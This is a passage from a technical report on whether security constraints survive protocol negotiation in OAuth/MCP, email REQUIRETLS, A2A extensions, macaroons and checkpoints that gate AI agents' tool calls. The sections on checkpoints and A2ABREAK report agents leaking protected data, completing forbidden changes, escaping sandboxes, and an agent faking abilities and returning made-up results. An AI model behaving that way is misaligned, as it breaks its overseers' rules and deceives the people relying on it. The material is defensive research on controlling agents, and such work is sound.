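3. The server stores the challenge with the code it issues.
4. The app sends back the code together with the verifier.
5. The server hashes the verifier and issues a token only if the result matches the challenge.

PKCE stops a thief who has only the OAuth authorization code from exchanging it for an access token. But it works by adding parameters to existing OAuth messages, and a server that does not support PKCE ignores them.

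| What the app sends | What the server supports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A challenge | PKCE | A protected login |
| A challenge | PKCE, but not this way of computing the challenge | An error |
| A challenge | OAuth without PKCE | An unprotected login |
| No challenge | PKCE, and requires it | An error |
| No challenge | PKCE, but accepts older apps | An unprotected login |

In the third row, the login works and the server's replies look normal, so neither the app nor the user learns that a stolen code would also work. Sakimura and colleagues wrote that apps "do not need to know" whether a server supports PKCE and should send the parameters to every server. This advice helps spread a new protection, because the parameters do no harm on old servers, but it does not help an app that should refuse to log in without the protection.

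Ten years later, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) required authorization servers to support PKCE and to offer a way to detect that support. It recommended using the `code_challenge_methods_supported` field in the server's published metadata.

An attacker may also remove the challenge from the first message so that the server treats the app as an older one. The app still sends the verifier in the second message, so the server can detect the removal. The server must reject a verifier if it never received a challenge.

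### Refusing to log in without a declaration

MCP uses OAuth for logins to remote servers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July revision, requires the host to check the authorization server's metadata before login. If `code_challenge_methods_supported` is absent, the host "MUST refuse to proceed".

An MCP host must reject a provider that does not declare support for PKCE, even if the provider supports it, so the rule can block a safe login. OpenID Connect's metadata format does not define the field for declaring this support, although providers commonly include it. MCP requires providers that omit the field to add it, which is a small change, and users who cannot log in will probably alert them to the problem.

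The same revision is less strict about two other protections.

| Protection | What it prevents | What happens if the authorization server does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| PKCE | A thief exchanging a stolen code | The host must refuse to log in. |
| `iss`, which identifies the authorization server that sent a response | A malicious authorization server obtaining a code that an honest one issued | The host may continue. |
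| `resource`, which names the MCP server that a token is for | Someone using a token for one server on another | The host sends the parameter anyway, and the authorization server may ignore it. |

For now, `iss` protects a code only if the authorization server sends it. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that a future version will expect hosts to reject responses without it, and asked authorization servers to start sending it now.

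Hosts send `resource` whether or not the authorization server advertises support for it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP. If the authorization server ignores it, the MCP server should catch the problem at the next step, because it must reject any token that it can't verify was meant for it. The user then sees a failed login instead of receiving a token that works in too many places.

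### Email that relays must protect or return

Email often passes through several relays. By default, a relay encrypts the connection to the next one if it can and otherwise sends the message unencrypted. *SMTP Require TLS Option* (Fenton, 2019) specifies REQUIRETLS, a mark that forbids relays from sending a particular message unencrypted. (TLS is the encryption that secure websites use.) Before a relay passes on a marked message, it must, among other things, set up an encrypted connection to the next relay and confirm that the next relay supports REQUIRETLS.

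1. It looks up the next server by a method that resists forgery.
2. It opens an encrypted connection and verifies the server's certificate.
3. It checks that the server lists `REQUIRETLS` among its features.
4. It sends the message with the mark, and the next server takes on the same duty.

If these steps fail for every mail server at the recipient's domain, the relay must not send the message and must notify the sender. The notice should include the code 5.7.30 if the next server does not support REQUIRETLS, and 5.7.10 if the relay could not set up encryption.

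The notice can also go missing. It needs protection too, because it usually includes the original message's header, but it may travel back through relays that do not support REQUIRETLS. By default, the mail server Postfix removes the mark from the notice and returns only the header. This makes the sender more likely to learn of the failure, but an eavesdropper might read details such as the subject line.

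Fenton also defines an opposite instruction, `TLS-Required: No`. A sender can use it to ask relays to deliver a message even if encryption fails, for example when reporting that a mail server's certificate has expired. It is an ordinary header line and can pass through relays that do not support it. A relay that ignores it may be stricter than the sender wanted but never more permissive, so only the restriction requires every relay to declare support.

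REQUIRETLS is difficult to adopt because every relay must support it. If half of all relays did, independently of one another, a marked message sent through three relays would arrive only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. As of 2025, only a few servers supported it, according to the Postfix project. Postfix 3.11 therefore lets operators choose how strictly to enforce the mark.

| Setting | What Postfix does if the next server does not support REQUIRETLS |
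|---|---|
| `enforce` | Returns the message to the sender |
| `opportunistic+starttls` | Delivers the message if the server supports encryption |
| `opportunistic` | Delivers the message as if the sender had never asked, even without encryption |

Postfix defaults to `enforce` for outside servers and `opportunistic` for internal ones, because mailbox software and content filters have historically not supported the REQUIRETLS mark. But Postfix also declares support for REQUIRETLS by default, and its documentation suggests `opportunistic` for all deliveries as an option for personal domains that only need to receive marked mail. A server set up this way may forward a marked message unencrypted, despite having declared support. Postfix can log this as `requiretls:nostarttls`, but the sender can't see the server operator's log.

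### Falling back or rejecting in MCP

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host and server negotiate over extensions, which are optional additions to the core protocol. The host lists the extensions it supports in every request, and the server lists its own when the host sends a `server/discover` request. If only one side supports an extension, MCP's *Versioning and Compatibility* requires that side to either revert to the core protocol's behaviour or reject the request with an error.

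According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, a server that adds a visual interface, for example, should still return useful text to hosts that cannot show it, while a server that requires a particular login extension can reject hosts without it. The guide recommends rejection when an extension is mandatory. But the declaration has no common field for marking an extension as mandatory, so the developers of the program that supports the extension decide whether to fall back or reject.

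The bank with the payment tool could turn its private `_meta` key into an extension that requires a second approver. A hospital could write one that requires servers to delete patient records after each call.

| Side that supports the extension | If it reverts to core behaviour | If it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's server | The payment goes through without a second approver. | The server returns an error and makes no payment. |
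| The hospital's host | The host sends the record, and the server may keep it. | The host withholds the record and can tell the user why. |

Reverting is silent in both rows because the other program exchanges ordinary messages and detects no problem to report. MCP recommends that extensions document their fallback, but the person making the payment is unlikely to read that documentation.

An extension still helps the bank more than a `_meta` key would, because the bank's server can detect that the host has not declared support and refuse the request before any money moves. The hospital has less protection. A server receives the host's list of supported extensions with every request, but the host gets the server's list only if it requests it, which MCP does not require. A host that doesn't request the list could send a patient's record before checking whether the server will delete it.

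A strict server would probably turn away many hosts at first. Extensions are off until a developer enables them, and MCP's software libraries do not have to support any. Before July 2026, the published message format had no field for declaring extensions, so an older library might not pass on a correct declaration. The bank's server would then refuse a host that could have followed its rule.

MCP is stricter when the two sides use different versions of the core protocol. A current server that does not support the requested version must return an error listing the versions it supports. Servers from before July 2026 may reject a new host's request, not respond, or even process it under the old rules. MCP therefore recommends that new hosts first send `server/discover` to servers on the user's own machine, so that an old server fails on a harmless request.

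### Required extensions between agents

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different organisations give each other tasks. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its skills and lists its extensions. A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A* explains how another program, the client, activates these extensions.

1. The client reads the card, where the agent may have marked an extension `required: true`.
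2. The client lists the extensions it wants to use in the `A2A-Extensions` header of its request.
3. The agent activates those it supports and may ignore the rest.
4. The agent's response should list the extensions it activated.

The client has to repeat the second step for every request. If it leaves out a required extension, version 1.0 of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the agent to return an `ExtensionSupportRequiredError`. Unlike MCP, A2A has a field where the agent's author can mark an extension as mandatory, and clients can read it before they send anything.

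The guidance advises authors not to mark "data-only" extensions as required. These add information to the card without affecting requests or responses, such as details of how the agent complies with European privacy law. An earlier version, A2A Protocol's *Extensions*, explains that this is because such data does not directly affect how clients make requests. But such data can restrict what a client does with the response. If a card states that the agent's answers are for internal use only, a client that does not understand this restriction can still make valid requests and then publish the answers.

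The advice applies to labels in the card. An extension that instead adds a label to every message changes the messages, so its author may mark it as required. The earlier guide's example is a healthcare extension that makes clients encrypt patient information. Authors could also ignore the advice, since the specification's error rule applies to any extension marked as required. In either case, the agent can check only that the client listed the extension and used the right format, not whether the client kept the answers internal.

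### What a client can demand of an agent

The `required` field lets an agent impose conditions on its clients, but clients have no equivalent. Suppose a law firm sends a contract to a translation agent and asks it to activate an extension that means "delete the text afterwards". An agent that does not support this extension can ignore the request and still return the translation.

The firm's software can look for the extension in the Agent Card and withhold the contract if the extension is missing. This is the only check before the text leaves the firm.

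The firm can also check whether the response lists the extension as activated, but by then the agent already has the contract. A2A only recommends sending this list, so a missing entry could mean that the agent did not activate the extension or that it activated the extension without reporting it. The firm could try to cancel the task, but A2A does not guarantee that cancellation succeeds, and cancelling would not delete the agent's copy of the contract.

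A client has more control over the version of the core protocol, because an agent must return an error if it does not support the version requested. If A2A's maintainers made deletion part of a future version, the firm could insist on deletion by requesting that version. It cannot insist on an extension in the same way. An agent that supports only version 1 of the deletion extension should ignore a request for version 2 and must not substitute version 1, so the firm would get no deletion.

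### A formal analysis of five protocols

In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues checked five agent protocols, including MCP, A2A and the Agent Client Protocol, against 11 kinds of security property. They turned each specification into a model of the states a system can be in, then used a program to search for sequences of up to 12 operations that broke a property. They replayed these sequences on real software where they could.

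All five specifications failed one of the properties, fail-secure defaults. The most severe case was the Agent Client Protocol, which does not limit where an agent may write files and makes asking for permission optional. An agent can therefore follow the specification and still change security-sensitive files outside the user's project.

A failure in this analysis means that a specification permits an unsafe sequence, not that existing programs carry it out. In MCP's case, the software's web transport made up for the gap in the specification. The property also varied by protocol, covering file access in one and replayed messages in another, for example, so the result does not measure how often negotiation ends in a silent fallback. Zheng and colleagues tested software that predates both MCP's July revision and A2A 1.0, so they did not examine the current extension rules.

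Eight other models covered pairs of protocols joined by a bridge, such as a program that passes the result of an MCP tool to an A2A agent. Across these models, 30 of 43 security requirements failed. In some pairs, the two protocols had different consent rules, and the bridge resolved the difference silently.

Bridges are a problem for negotiation because each negotiation takes place between only two programs. If the bank's server requires a second approver, it can learn from the bridge's declaration what the bridge supports, but not what the agent behind the bridge will do. REQUIRETLS solves this for email by having each relay require the same support from the next. Zheng and colleagues found that no agent protocol makes anyone responsible for security across a bridge.

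### False and missing declarations

Even between two programs, negotiation works only if declarations are true and arrive intact.

| | The program applies the rule | The program does not apply the rule |
|---|---|---|
| It declares support | The other side can rely on the rule. | The other side relies on a rule that nobody applies. |
| It declares nothing | The other side refuses or falls back unnecessarily. | The other side refuses or falls back. |

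A partner that refuses whenever a declaration is missing can still be misled by a false one. Postfix with the `opportunistic` setting can mislead a partner this way even if nobody intends to deceive. Two programs may also use the same name for different rules. MCP extensions keep their identifier after an incompatible change, although those still in development should add a revision number, whereas A2A requires a new identifier.

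A gateway can remove a correct declaration. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements*, part of the manual for an A2A gateway, lists a "Strip (silently remove)" action that an operator can apply to any extension. If the gateway strips an extension that the agent requires, the agent returns an error, which somebody can investigate. But the agent doesn't require the law firm's deletion extension, so if that is stripped, it translates the contract and keeps the text. The firm could find out only by noticing that the response doesn't list the extension. The same gateway can reject requests that lack a chosen extension, so an operator could use it to enforce a rule.

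Attackers can also tamper with negotiation. Fenton describes an attack that replaces the email command for starting encryption with something meaningless, such as `XXXXXXXX`. Encryption then fails, and an ordinary relay sends the message unencrypted, while a relay that follows REQUIRETLS refuses to send it. A REQUIRETLS relay also reads the next server's list of features only after encryption has started, which makes the list hard for an outsider to alter. A dishonest relay could still falsely claim support or remove the REQUIRETLS mark from a message. Fenton leaves this threat aside because relays can already read the messages they carry.

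A2A lets an agent sign its card, which would reveal later changes, but signing is optional and a signature does not make the card's claims true. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 1.0 of A2A and found 11 vulnerabilities that remain even when everyone follows the specification and uses every optional safeguard, including signed cards. In one, an agent advertises abilities it does not have, receives confidential data and returns made-up results. A2A hides an agent's internal workings from its clients by design, so the law firm could verify who signed the promise to delete its contract but not whether the agent deleted the contract.

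## Enforcement that does not rely on the component's understanding

The law firm has to trust the translation agent to delete its contract, because only the agent can apply that rule. Other designs remove this dependence. A service can build the rule into the credential that gives access, a publisher can make the content unreadable to software that has not accepted the rule, or an operator can have a separate component check each action before it runs. A program that ignores the rule is then refused the data or action it requested.

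### Restrictions inside a credential

An ordinary login cookie gives full access to whoever holds it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a credential, the macaroon, that its holder can restrict before passing it on. Each restriction, called a caveat, is a condition on the request, such as `operation = read`. A holder can add caveats without contacting the service that issued the macaroon, but cannot remove them.

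The construction uses HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. The service keeps a secret root key K and starts a chain from the macaroon's identifier:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat 1)
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveat 2)
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, caveat 3)

Each code is the key for the next one. The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in plain text and only the last code. *Macaroons are Better Than Cookies!*, the manual for the libmacaroons software library, works through an example for an imaginary bank.

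| Caveat added | Start of the new code |
|---|---|
| None (the bank issues the macaroon) | `e3d9` |
| `account = 3735928559` | `1efe` |
| `time < 2020-01-01T00:00` | `b5f0` |
| `email = alice@example.org` | `ddf5` |

Suppose an app receives the finished macaroon and deletes the email caveat. The bank recomputes the chain over the two remaining caveats and gets the code that starts with `b5f0`. The macaroon still ends with the `ddf5` code, so the bank refuses it. The app cannot supply the `b5f0` code, because it never received that code and cannot compute it from the `ddf5` code. Whoever added the last caveat still has the wider macaroon, so a caveat binds only those who receive the narrowed version.

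The bank authorises a request only if the chain is intact and every caveat is true of the request. Its developers give the verifier the facts of the request, such as the account number and the customer's email address, and a function that compares a time limit with the clock. If Alice adds `action = deposit`, the verifier accepts her deposits because the developers also supply the request's action. If she adds `OS = Windows XP`, the verifier finds no matching fact or function and refuses the request.

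The verifier must reject a macaroon that contains a caveat it does not recognise, because every caveat is a restriction and skipping one would permit more than its author intended. This requires no must-understand flag, since the verifier looks for proof that each caveat holds and has none for an unrecognised caveat. Alice also learns of the problem the first time she uses the macaroon.

Macaroons do not help if the issuer forgets a restriction. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, by the hosting company Fly.io, warns that a macaroon without caveats permits everything. Old macaroons can also become too powerful when a service changes. Birgisson and colleagues consider a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Its existing macaroons may not mention operations, so they would permit deletion unless the service denies it by default.

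A caveat can also require proof from a third party, so the service checking the macaroon does not need to understand the condition. The bank that wanted a second approver could add a caveat naming an approval service. The payment system would accept the macaroon only with a signed proof from that service, and would need no code to decide who counts as an approver. Fly.io uses such caveats to require a fresh login through Google or GitHub.

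The main drawback is that anyone who can check a macaroon can also create one, because both need the root key. Fly.io has thousands of servers and did not want all of them to be able to issue credentials, so it checks the codes on a physically isolated service. Public-key signatures avoid this problem but were much slower when Birgisson and colleagues measured them, at 458 microseconds for an RSA signature compared with 2.8 for an HMAC.

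### Narrowed credentials for agents

Some agent systems now use macaroons. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a company whose agents answer questions such as "Salary of Project Phoenix lead?" Before any agent starts, the company's identity server selects the permissions most relevant to the question and writes them into a macaroon. One agent adds `domain=projects` and passes the macaroon to a second, which adds `op=read` and passes it to a third. If the third agent's model mistakenly issues a command to delete the project, the service refuses it because the macaroon now allows only reads.

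Veski and colleagues found that an agent could narrow a macaroon about 30 times faster than it could get a narrower OAuth token, which requires a request to the identity server. The chain guarantees only that permissions never grow. A trained text encoder first selects the permissions by comparing the question with those available, and it picked exactly the right set in about 90% of tests. In the rest, an agent could have more access than it needed or too little to finish its task.

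Caveats can express time limits, as in the bank's macaroon, and limits on a tool's arguments, as in examples from Birgisson and colleagues. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for a different agent credential, overstates its case when it objects that caveats are too simple to express either of these, or budgets. The objection is stronger for budgets, because a caveat can state a limit but cannot record how much an agent has spent. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a gateway records this spending. An agent there can delegate only the same action on the same resource, with no larger a budget and no later an expiry date than its own.

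### Content that unaware software cannot open

A credential protects data only while a service guards it. If the data has to leave the owner's systems, the owner can encrypt it and withhold the key. A hospital that shares scans with researchers might work like this:

1. The hospital encrypts the scans and publishes a policy with them, for example that nobody may export copies.
2. A researcher's program asks the hospital's key server for the key and proves which program it is.
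3. The server checks whether that program is on a list of software that applies the policy.
4. The server releases the key or returns an error.

A program written before the policy existed gets unreadable data, so it fails closed and the failure is obvious. Deleting the policy does not make the file readable either. Fly.io protects customers' disks in a related way, by requiring its servers to present a macaroon to a key store to get the key that decrypts a disk. A caveat can tie that macaroon to one machine, so a stolen copy is useless elsewhere.

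After the hospital releases the key, the program can read the scans, and only its own code prevents it from exporting them. The hospital therefore has to trust every program on the list. This is a problem for open-source software because anyone may build their own version, with or without the policy check, so the key server has to release keys only to particular builds that the hospital has approved. A researcher who fixes a bug loses access until the hospital approves the repaired version. Streaming services use a similar design to protect films in browsers. A closed component decrypts the video, and the makers of an independent browser need the supplier's permission to include it.

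There are also drawbacks for users, who usually need a connection to the key server. The server can record who opens which file and when. If the owner shuts it down, files without a stored key become unreadable. A screen reader that is not on the list may not work, even though its user is allowed to read the document.

A new file type is easier to set up because it needs no key server. A developer could publish a model in a format that existing loaders reject, and require new loaders to display the usage policy first. This works only if old software refuses the file, and Internet Explorer 6 did not refuse Hickson's file type for sandboxed HTML. The protection also ends when somebody converts the model to an ordinary format, as people who make quantised copies routinely do. The developer also loses every user with an old loader, including those who would have followed the policy.

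### A separate checkpoint for each action

Out-of-band enforcement applies a constraint in a separate component that the constrained software cannot bypass. For an agent, this separate component usually sits between the model's tool calls and the systems they reach.

Akidau et al. demonstrate this kind of enforcement with agents that manage investments for several clients. An agent that needs a client's holdings calls `get-positions` without naming the client. The gateway identifies the agent from its credential and adds the client itself, so the model cannot enter the wrong one. Orders above a set value wait for a person's approval, and smaller ones go straight to the broker. The threshold is in the platform's settings, not the agent's instructions, so compaction cannot remove it.

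Two later systems use the same principle but intercept different things.

| System | What it intercepts | Who writes the policy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redpanda's data platform (Akidau et al.) | Tool calls, model calls and messages between agents | The platform's administrators | A demonstration without measurements |
| Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement | Each tool request and its response | The data's owner sets the maximum, and an agent's policy can only reduce it | 3,621 trials on simulated business software |
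| OpenAgentFlow | Screen actions, API calls and tool calls by several agents | Whoever runs the shared rule store | 300 designed cases, 1,220 benchmark cases and 98 Android runs |

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes the middle system, which handles a call in five steps.

1. The platform identifies the agent without using anything the agent wrote.
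2. A connector translates the call into an action, a resource and a list of fields.
3. The checkpoint denies the call, holds it for an outside decision or permits it. It denies anything that the owner's policy does not permit.
4. It narrows a permitted request, for example to the tickets of one project.
5. It removes forbidden records and fields from the response before the model receives it.

The trials used four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and copies of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. One group of agents had six data-handling rules in its prompt. Another group had the same prompt plus the checkpoint.

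| Outcome | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| A protected value appeared in the final answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| The agent completed a forbidden change | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent fulfilled the task | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent fulfilled the task safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

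The prompt rules reduced the share of final answers containing a protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data reached the model in about half the trials with or without the rules, so an operator who read only the answers would have thought the rules were working.

The raw rates exaggerate the benefit somewhat, because some scenarios had more variants than others. When Millstone and colleagues weighted each scenario equally, the checkpoint reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% interval 27.7 to 54.9). Part of the fall in fulfilled tasks was intended, since 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy denied or held for approval. Only five tasks should have passed unchanged, which is too few to estimate how often the checkpoint would obstruct ordinary work.

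The checkpoint in the experiment narrowed searches by adding conditions to the agent's query. In 116 trials, the simulated software could not process the combined query and silently fell back to a simpler one, which made the search too broad in 65 cases. Excluding all 116 trials hardly changed the result (40.5 points). The design requires a connector to deny a call if it cannot guarantee that the backend will apply both the agent's conditions and the checkpoint's.

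Filtering can also mislead the agent. If the checkpoint removes three of ten customer records, the agent may report that there are seven customers. A notice that records were removed would correct this, but it could reveal that protected records exist.

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses rules that depend on more than one action. In its example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts the data in a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each action looks ordinary alone. The checkpoint records sensitive values as they leave protected sources and checks later actions by any agent for them, so it does not rely on an agent's own account of where a value came from.

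Fixed rules and value matching run first, and language models assess the cases they don't settle. On 1,220 recorded actions from a public benchmark, the system caught 96.6% of the unsafe ones and stopped 2.0% of the safe ones. Used alone to review every action, the same model caught slightly more of the unsafe ones (98.6%) but stopped 11.4% of the safe ones. In live runs on Android, the system blocked 82.5% of attacks, so it may be less effective for agents that operate a real phone than it was on the benchmark.

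### Combining restrictions without widening permission

An action often comes under several policies, such as those of the company, the user and two agents. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, define a way to combine them in which an extra policy can never add permission. In a simplified version, a policy has a set of permitted tools T, a budget B and a value h, which is 1 if a person must approve the action and 0 otherwise. The combination is

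(T₁, B₁, h₁) ⊗ (T₂, B₂, h₂) = (T₁ ∩ T₂, min(B₁, B₂), max(h₁, h₂)).

When two policies are combined, a tool stays available only if both permit it. The smaller budget applies, and approval is required if either policy requires it. The full version also allows memory access only if both policies permit it, takes the stricter security level, and keeps every record that either policy requires. Label propagation follows the same principle by taking the strictest label.

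Suppose a planning agent asks a worker agent to email a report to an outside address. The security levels and tools below come from a test in the paper, and the budgets and approval settings are illustrative.

| | Planner | Worker | Worker when the planner calls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security level | High | Low | High |
| Tools | search, write | search, write, email | search, write |
| Budget | $10 | $4 | $4 |
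| Approval required | No | Yes | Yes |

The worker can send email on its own behalf but not for the planner, so the planner cannot use the worker to get around its own limits. A third policy could remove `write` or lower the budget further, but it could not restore `email`, because an intersection contains only the tools that are in every set. The order of the policies makes no difference. The combination is no stricter than the policies require, so a tool that every policy permits stays available.

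The system must also reserve each worker's share of the budget before the worker starts, and the shares must add up to no more than the planner has left. Otherwise, if a planner with $10 left calls three workers at once and allows each to spend $4, they could spend $12.

Tripathi and colleagues, of Volkswagen Digital Services and the truck maker Scania, compared their system with ordinary role checks and lists of allowed tools on a workload of 842 unsafe events and 1,094 safe ones.

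| | Roles and tool lists | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe events stopped or restricted | 565 (67.1%) | 798 (94.8%) |
| Safe events stopped or restricted | 23 (2.1%) | 46 (4.2%) |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median delay per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

Of the 798 interventions, 121 were requests for a person's approval, so some of those actions could still go ahead. The other 44 unsafe events went through unrestricted, even though the combination rule worked as defined. Nine were attempts to leave a sandbox or reach the network, where the main cause was an incomplete classification of commands. Eight involved unauthorised tools, mainly because the tools' metadata was incomplete. Others mostly resulted from missing risk tags, mislabelled documents or ambiguous requests. Tripathi and colleagues separate these errors from faults in the rule with an inequality:

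P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(wrong facts) + P(unsafe action allowed | right facts).

The algebra reduces only the last term. A deletion tool wrongly labelled "read-only" could still run. Missing policies raise the same problem, because someone has to decide whether a worker without a tool list may use every tool or none.

### What a checkpoint cannot enforce

With a checkpoint, only one component has to understand the rule, instead of many agents, and the people who want the rule enforced can test and maintain that component. This is an improvement, but it does not work for every action or rule.

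A checkpoint controls only the actions that pass through it. Chen and colleagues exclude application behaviour that takes another path, and the trials by Millstone and colleagues did not cover streamed responses or MCP requests for anything other than tools. An action that the checkpoint does not cover goes ahead unchecked and leaves no entry in the checkpoint's log. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the credentials for the protected systems inside the checkpoint, as Millstone and colleagues do. The database then refuses any call that takes another path, because the call has no credential. Comparing the database's log with the checkpoint's would reveal any such calls that succeeded.

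The checkpoint also needs accurate descriptions of the data. To remove salaries from a response, it has to identify which part is the salary. Millstone and colleagues cite the survey of popular GitHub servers by Shi, Fu and colleagues, in which only 234 of 1,856 tools (12.6%) declared the structure of their output. For the rest, somebody has to write the description by hand and update it whenever the server changes. In the investment example, the agent estimates the value of each order, and the platform compares that estimate with the threshold. If the agent made an honest mistake and underestimated a large order, the order would go to the broker without approval, unless the platform recalculated the value.

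Some rules do not correspond to any action a checkpoint could recognise. Neither a checkpoint nor a model loader can enforce "research use only", because neither has information about what the answers are for. Tripathi and colleagues include a test of purpose in their rule for retrieving documents, but somebody has to state the purpose, and the system can only check whether the stated purpose is on a list. A macaroon with the caveat `purpose = research` has the same limitation. A service can instead check related facts, such as whether the account belongs to a university, but a university hospital might also use its account to treat patients.

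A rule that requires an action is hard to enforce for a different reason. The law firm wants the translation agent to delete the contract, but if the agent doesn't, a checkpoint has no action to block. The firm's own gateway could replace the names and prices before sending the contract, which limits what the agent can keep but may make the translation worse.

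## Testing whether a constraint survives

A rule may pass through a gateway, a summary and a sub-agent before it reaches the component that enforces it. Any of these can drop the rule while the job still finishes normally, so an operator has to test for the loss to find it before it causes an incident.

### Survival over several steps

Suppose a rule passes through k steps, and each step keeps it with probability s, independently of the others. The probability that the rule survives the whole path is sᵏ. With five steps that each keep 95% of rules,

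0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

so the rule is missing at the end of nearly a quarter of runs.

| Kept at each step | Kept after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

In practice, some steps drop more rules than others. If four steps each keep 99% of rules and a fifth keeps 70%, about 67% of rules survive all five. Making the four good steps perfect would raise this only to 70%, while improving the weak step to 99% would raise it to 95%.

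Losses are also rarely independent, as the repeated compactions in ProgramBench showed. If each of the five steps would lose 5% of rules, 95% survive the path when every step would lose the same rules, perhaps because the steps share a parser, and 75% survive when no two steps would lose the same rule. The 77% figure is therefore near the low end of the range, and measuring the actual survival rate requires testing the whole path.

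### A marker constraint

A marker constraint is a harmless rule that exists only for testing. Suppose a company's agent processes orders, compacts its history and hands the emailing to a sub-agent. The company could run this test:

1. Create an email address that the company controls and nobody uses.
2. Put a rule against emailing that address in the same place as the real rules.
3. Run a job long enough to trigger the usual compaction and handover.
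4. Ask the agent to email the address.
5. Look for the refusal, and check the mailbox.

If an email arrives, either the path lost the rule or some component ignored it, but the mistake has done no harm. The company also needs control runs without the rule, in which the email should arrive, because a broken mail server would also stop the email.

Even if every trial passes, the rule may still get lost occasionally. If the true loss rate is p, the probability of seeing no losses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

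p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. A service that runs 100,000 jobs a day could still lose the rule in 1,000 of them, and lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 clean trials.

The formula assumes that a lost rule always leads to a visible violation, but a model may happen to behave well without the rule. In Chen's compaction experiments, agents that had never received a rule broke it in only 47% of runs. If a lost rule leads to a violation with probability v, the bound becomes 3/(nv), or about 2% for 300 trials and v = 0.47. The tester can estimate v from the control runs. The tester can also search for the marker in the exact text that the model received before the last step, which detects the loss however the model behaves.

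Repeating the same trial is useful only if the result can vary. A parser that discards an unknown field does so every time, so a tester learns no more from 300 identical messages than from one. The tester should try different fields, programs and settings instead. Summaries written by a model do vary, so testing them requires many trials.

The bound also applies only to cases that resemble the trials. Compaction loses more constraints from long histories than from short ones, so a company that tested only short jobs would badly underestimate the losses in long ones. The company should also repeat the test whenever somebody updates a library or changes the summariser. Some violations leave nothing to check, so the law firm, for example, could not use a marker to find out whether the translation agent had deleted its contract.

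### Greasing

Nobody can run such a test on every receiver on the internet, so greasing builds the test into ordinary traffic. Senders regularly include meaningless values that receivers should ignore. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (RFC 8701; Benjamin, 2020) defined the technique for the TLS encryption protocol.

When a TLS connection starts, the browser usually lists the options it supports and the server chooses among them. The server must ignore options it does not know. A faulty server that rejects them will work normally until somebody introduces a new option, and by then the fault may be widespread. To expose the fault earlier, RFC 8701 reserves sets of values, such as `0x0A0A`, that will never have a meaning. A browser adds one or more of these values to its lists, which makes a faulty server fail at once.

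The failure has to be noticeable. If a browser varies the values on every connection, a faulty server might fail only one connection in four, and an automatic retry would hide three-quarters of those failures. Benjamin therefore recommends balancing variety with consistency, for instance by keeping the same arrangement for a whole software release. A browser also should not retry with the meaningless values removed.

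Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170), describe what can happen when software works around such faults. Some servers in the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, could not handle a standard way of extending requests. Other software fell back to sending requests without the extension, so the faulty servers appeared to work. In 2019, developers removed this fallback on an agreed date. That restored the extension, but coordinating the change took an enormous effort, and most clients could no longer reach a small number of servers and the names they served.

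Greasing has exposed faults in TLS, but Thomson and Pauly consider its general effectiveness unproven. It also encourages receivers to skip whatever they do not recognise, including restrictions.

Greasing also does not transfer directly to must-understand flags. Pardue, Pauly and Thaler (2026) explain in *Considerations For Maintaining Protocols Using Grease and Variability*, a July draft for the Internet Architecture Board, that greasing works only where receivers ignore all unknown values by default. Senders must not mark a meaningless value as mandatory or critical, because a correct receiver would refuse the message and the test would break the user's working connection.

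Greasing, the practice of sending meaningless values, can still help to find intermediaries that remove restrictions. Pardue and colleagues note that many intermediaries drop every extension they do not recognise. The connection still works, so the sender sees no error. They suggest that receivers log traffic that arrives without any meaningless values. If senders routinely added such a marker to optional safety metadata, then before any real restriction was lost, a receiver could detect an intermediary that strips the marker. The receiver would need a way to tell stripped messages from messages whose senders never add the marker.

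### Probing flags that demand refusal

To test whether a receiver obeys a must-understand flag, the sender has to send a separate message that requests no real work and contains an invented element marked as critical. The receiver should return an error. If it accepts the message, it is ignoring the flag.

*JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, 2015), the standard that defines the `crit` list for JOSE tokens, includes a test token whose `crit` list contains `http://example.invalid/UNDEFINED`. Every implementation must reject this token. But it is also unsigned, so a library that rejects all unsigned tokens would pass the test without reading `crit`. A better test would use two properly signed tokens that are identical except that one has the undefined critical extension. A correct library accepts the token without the extension and rejects the other.

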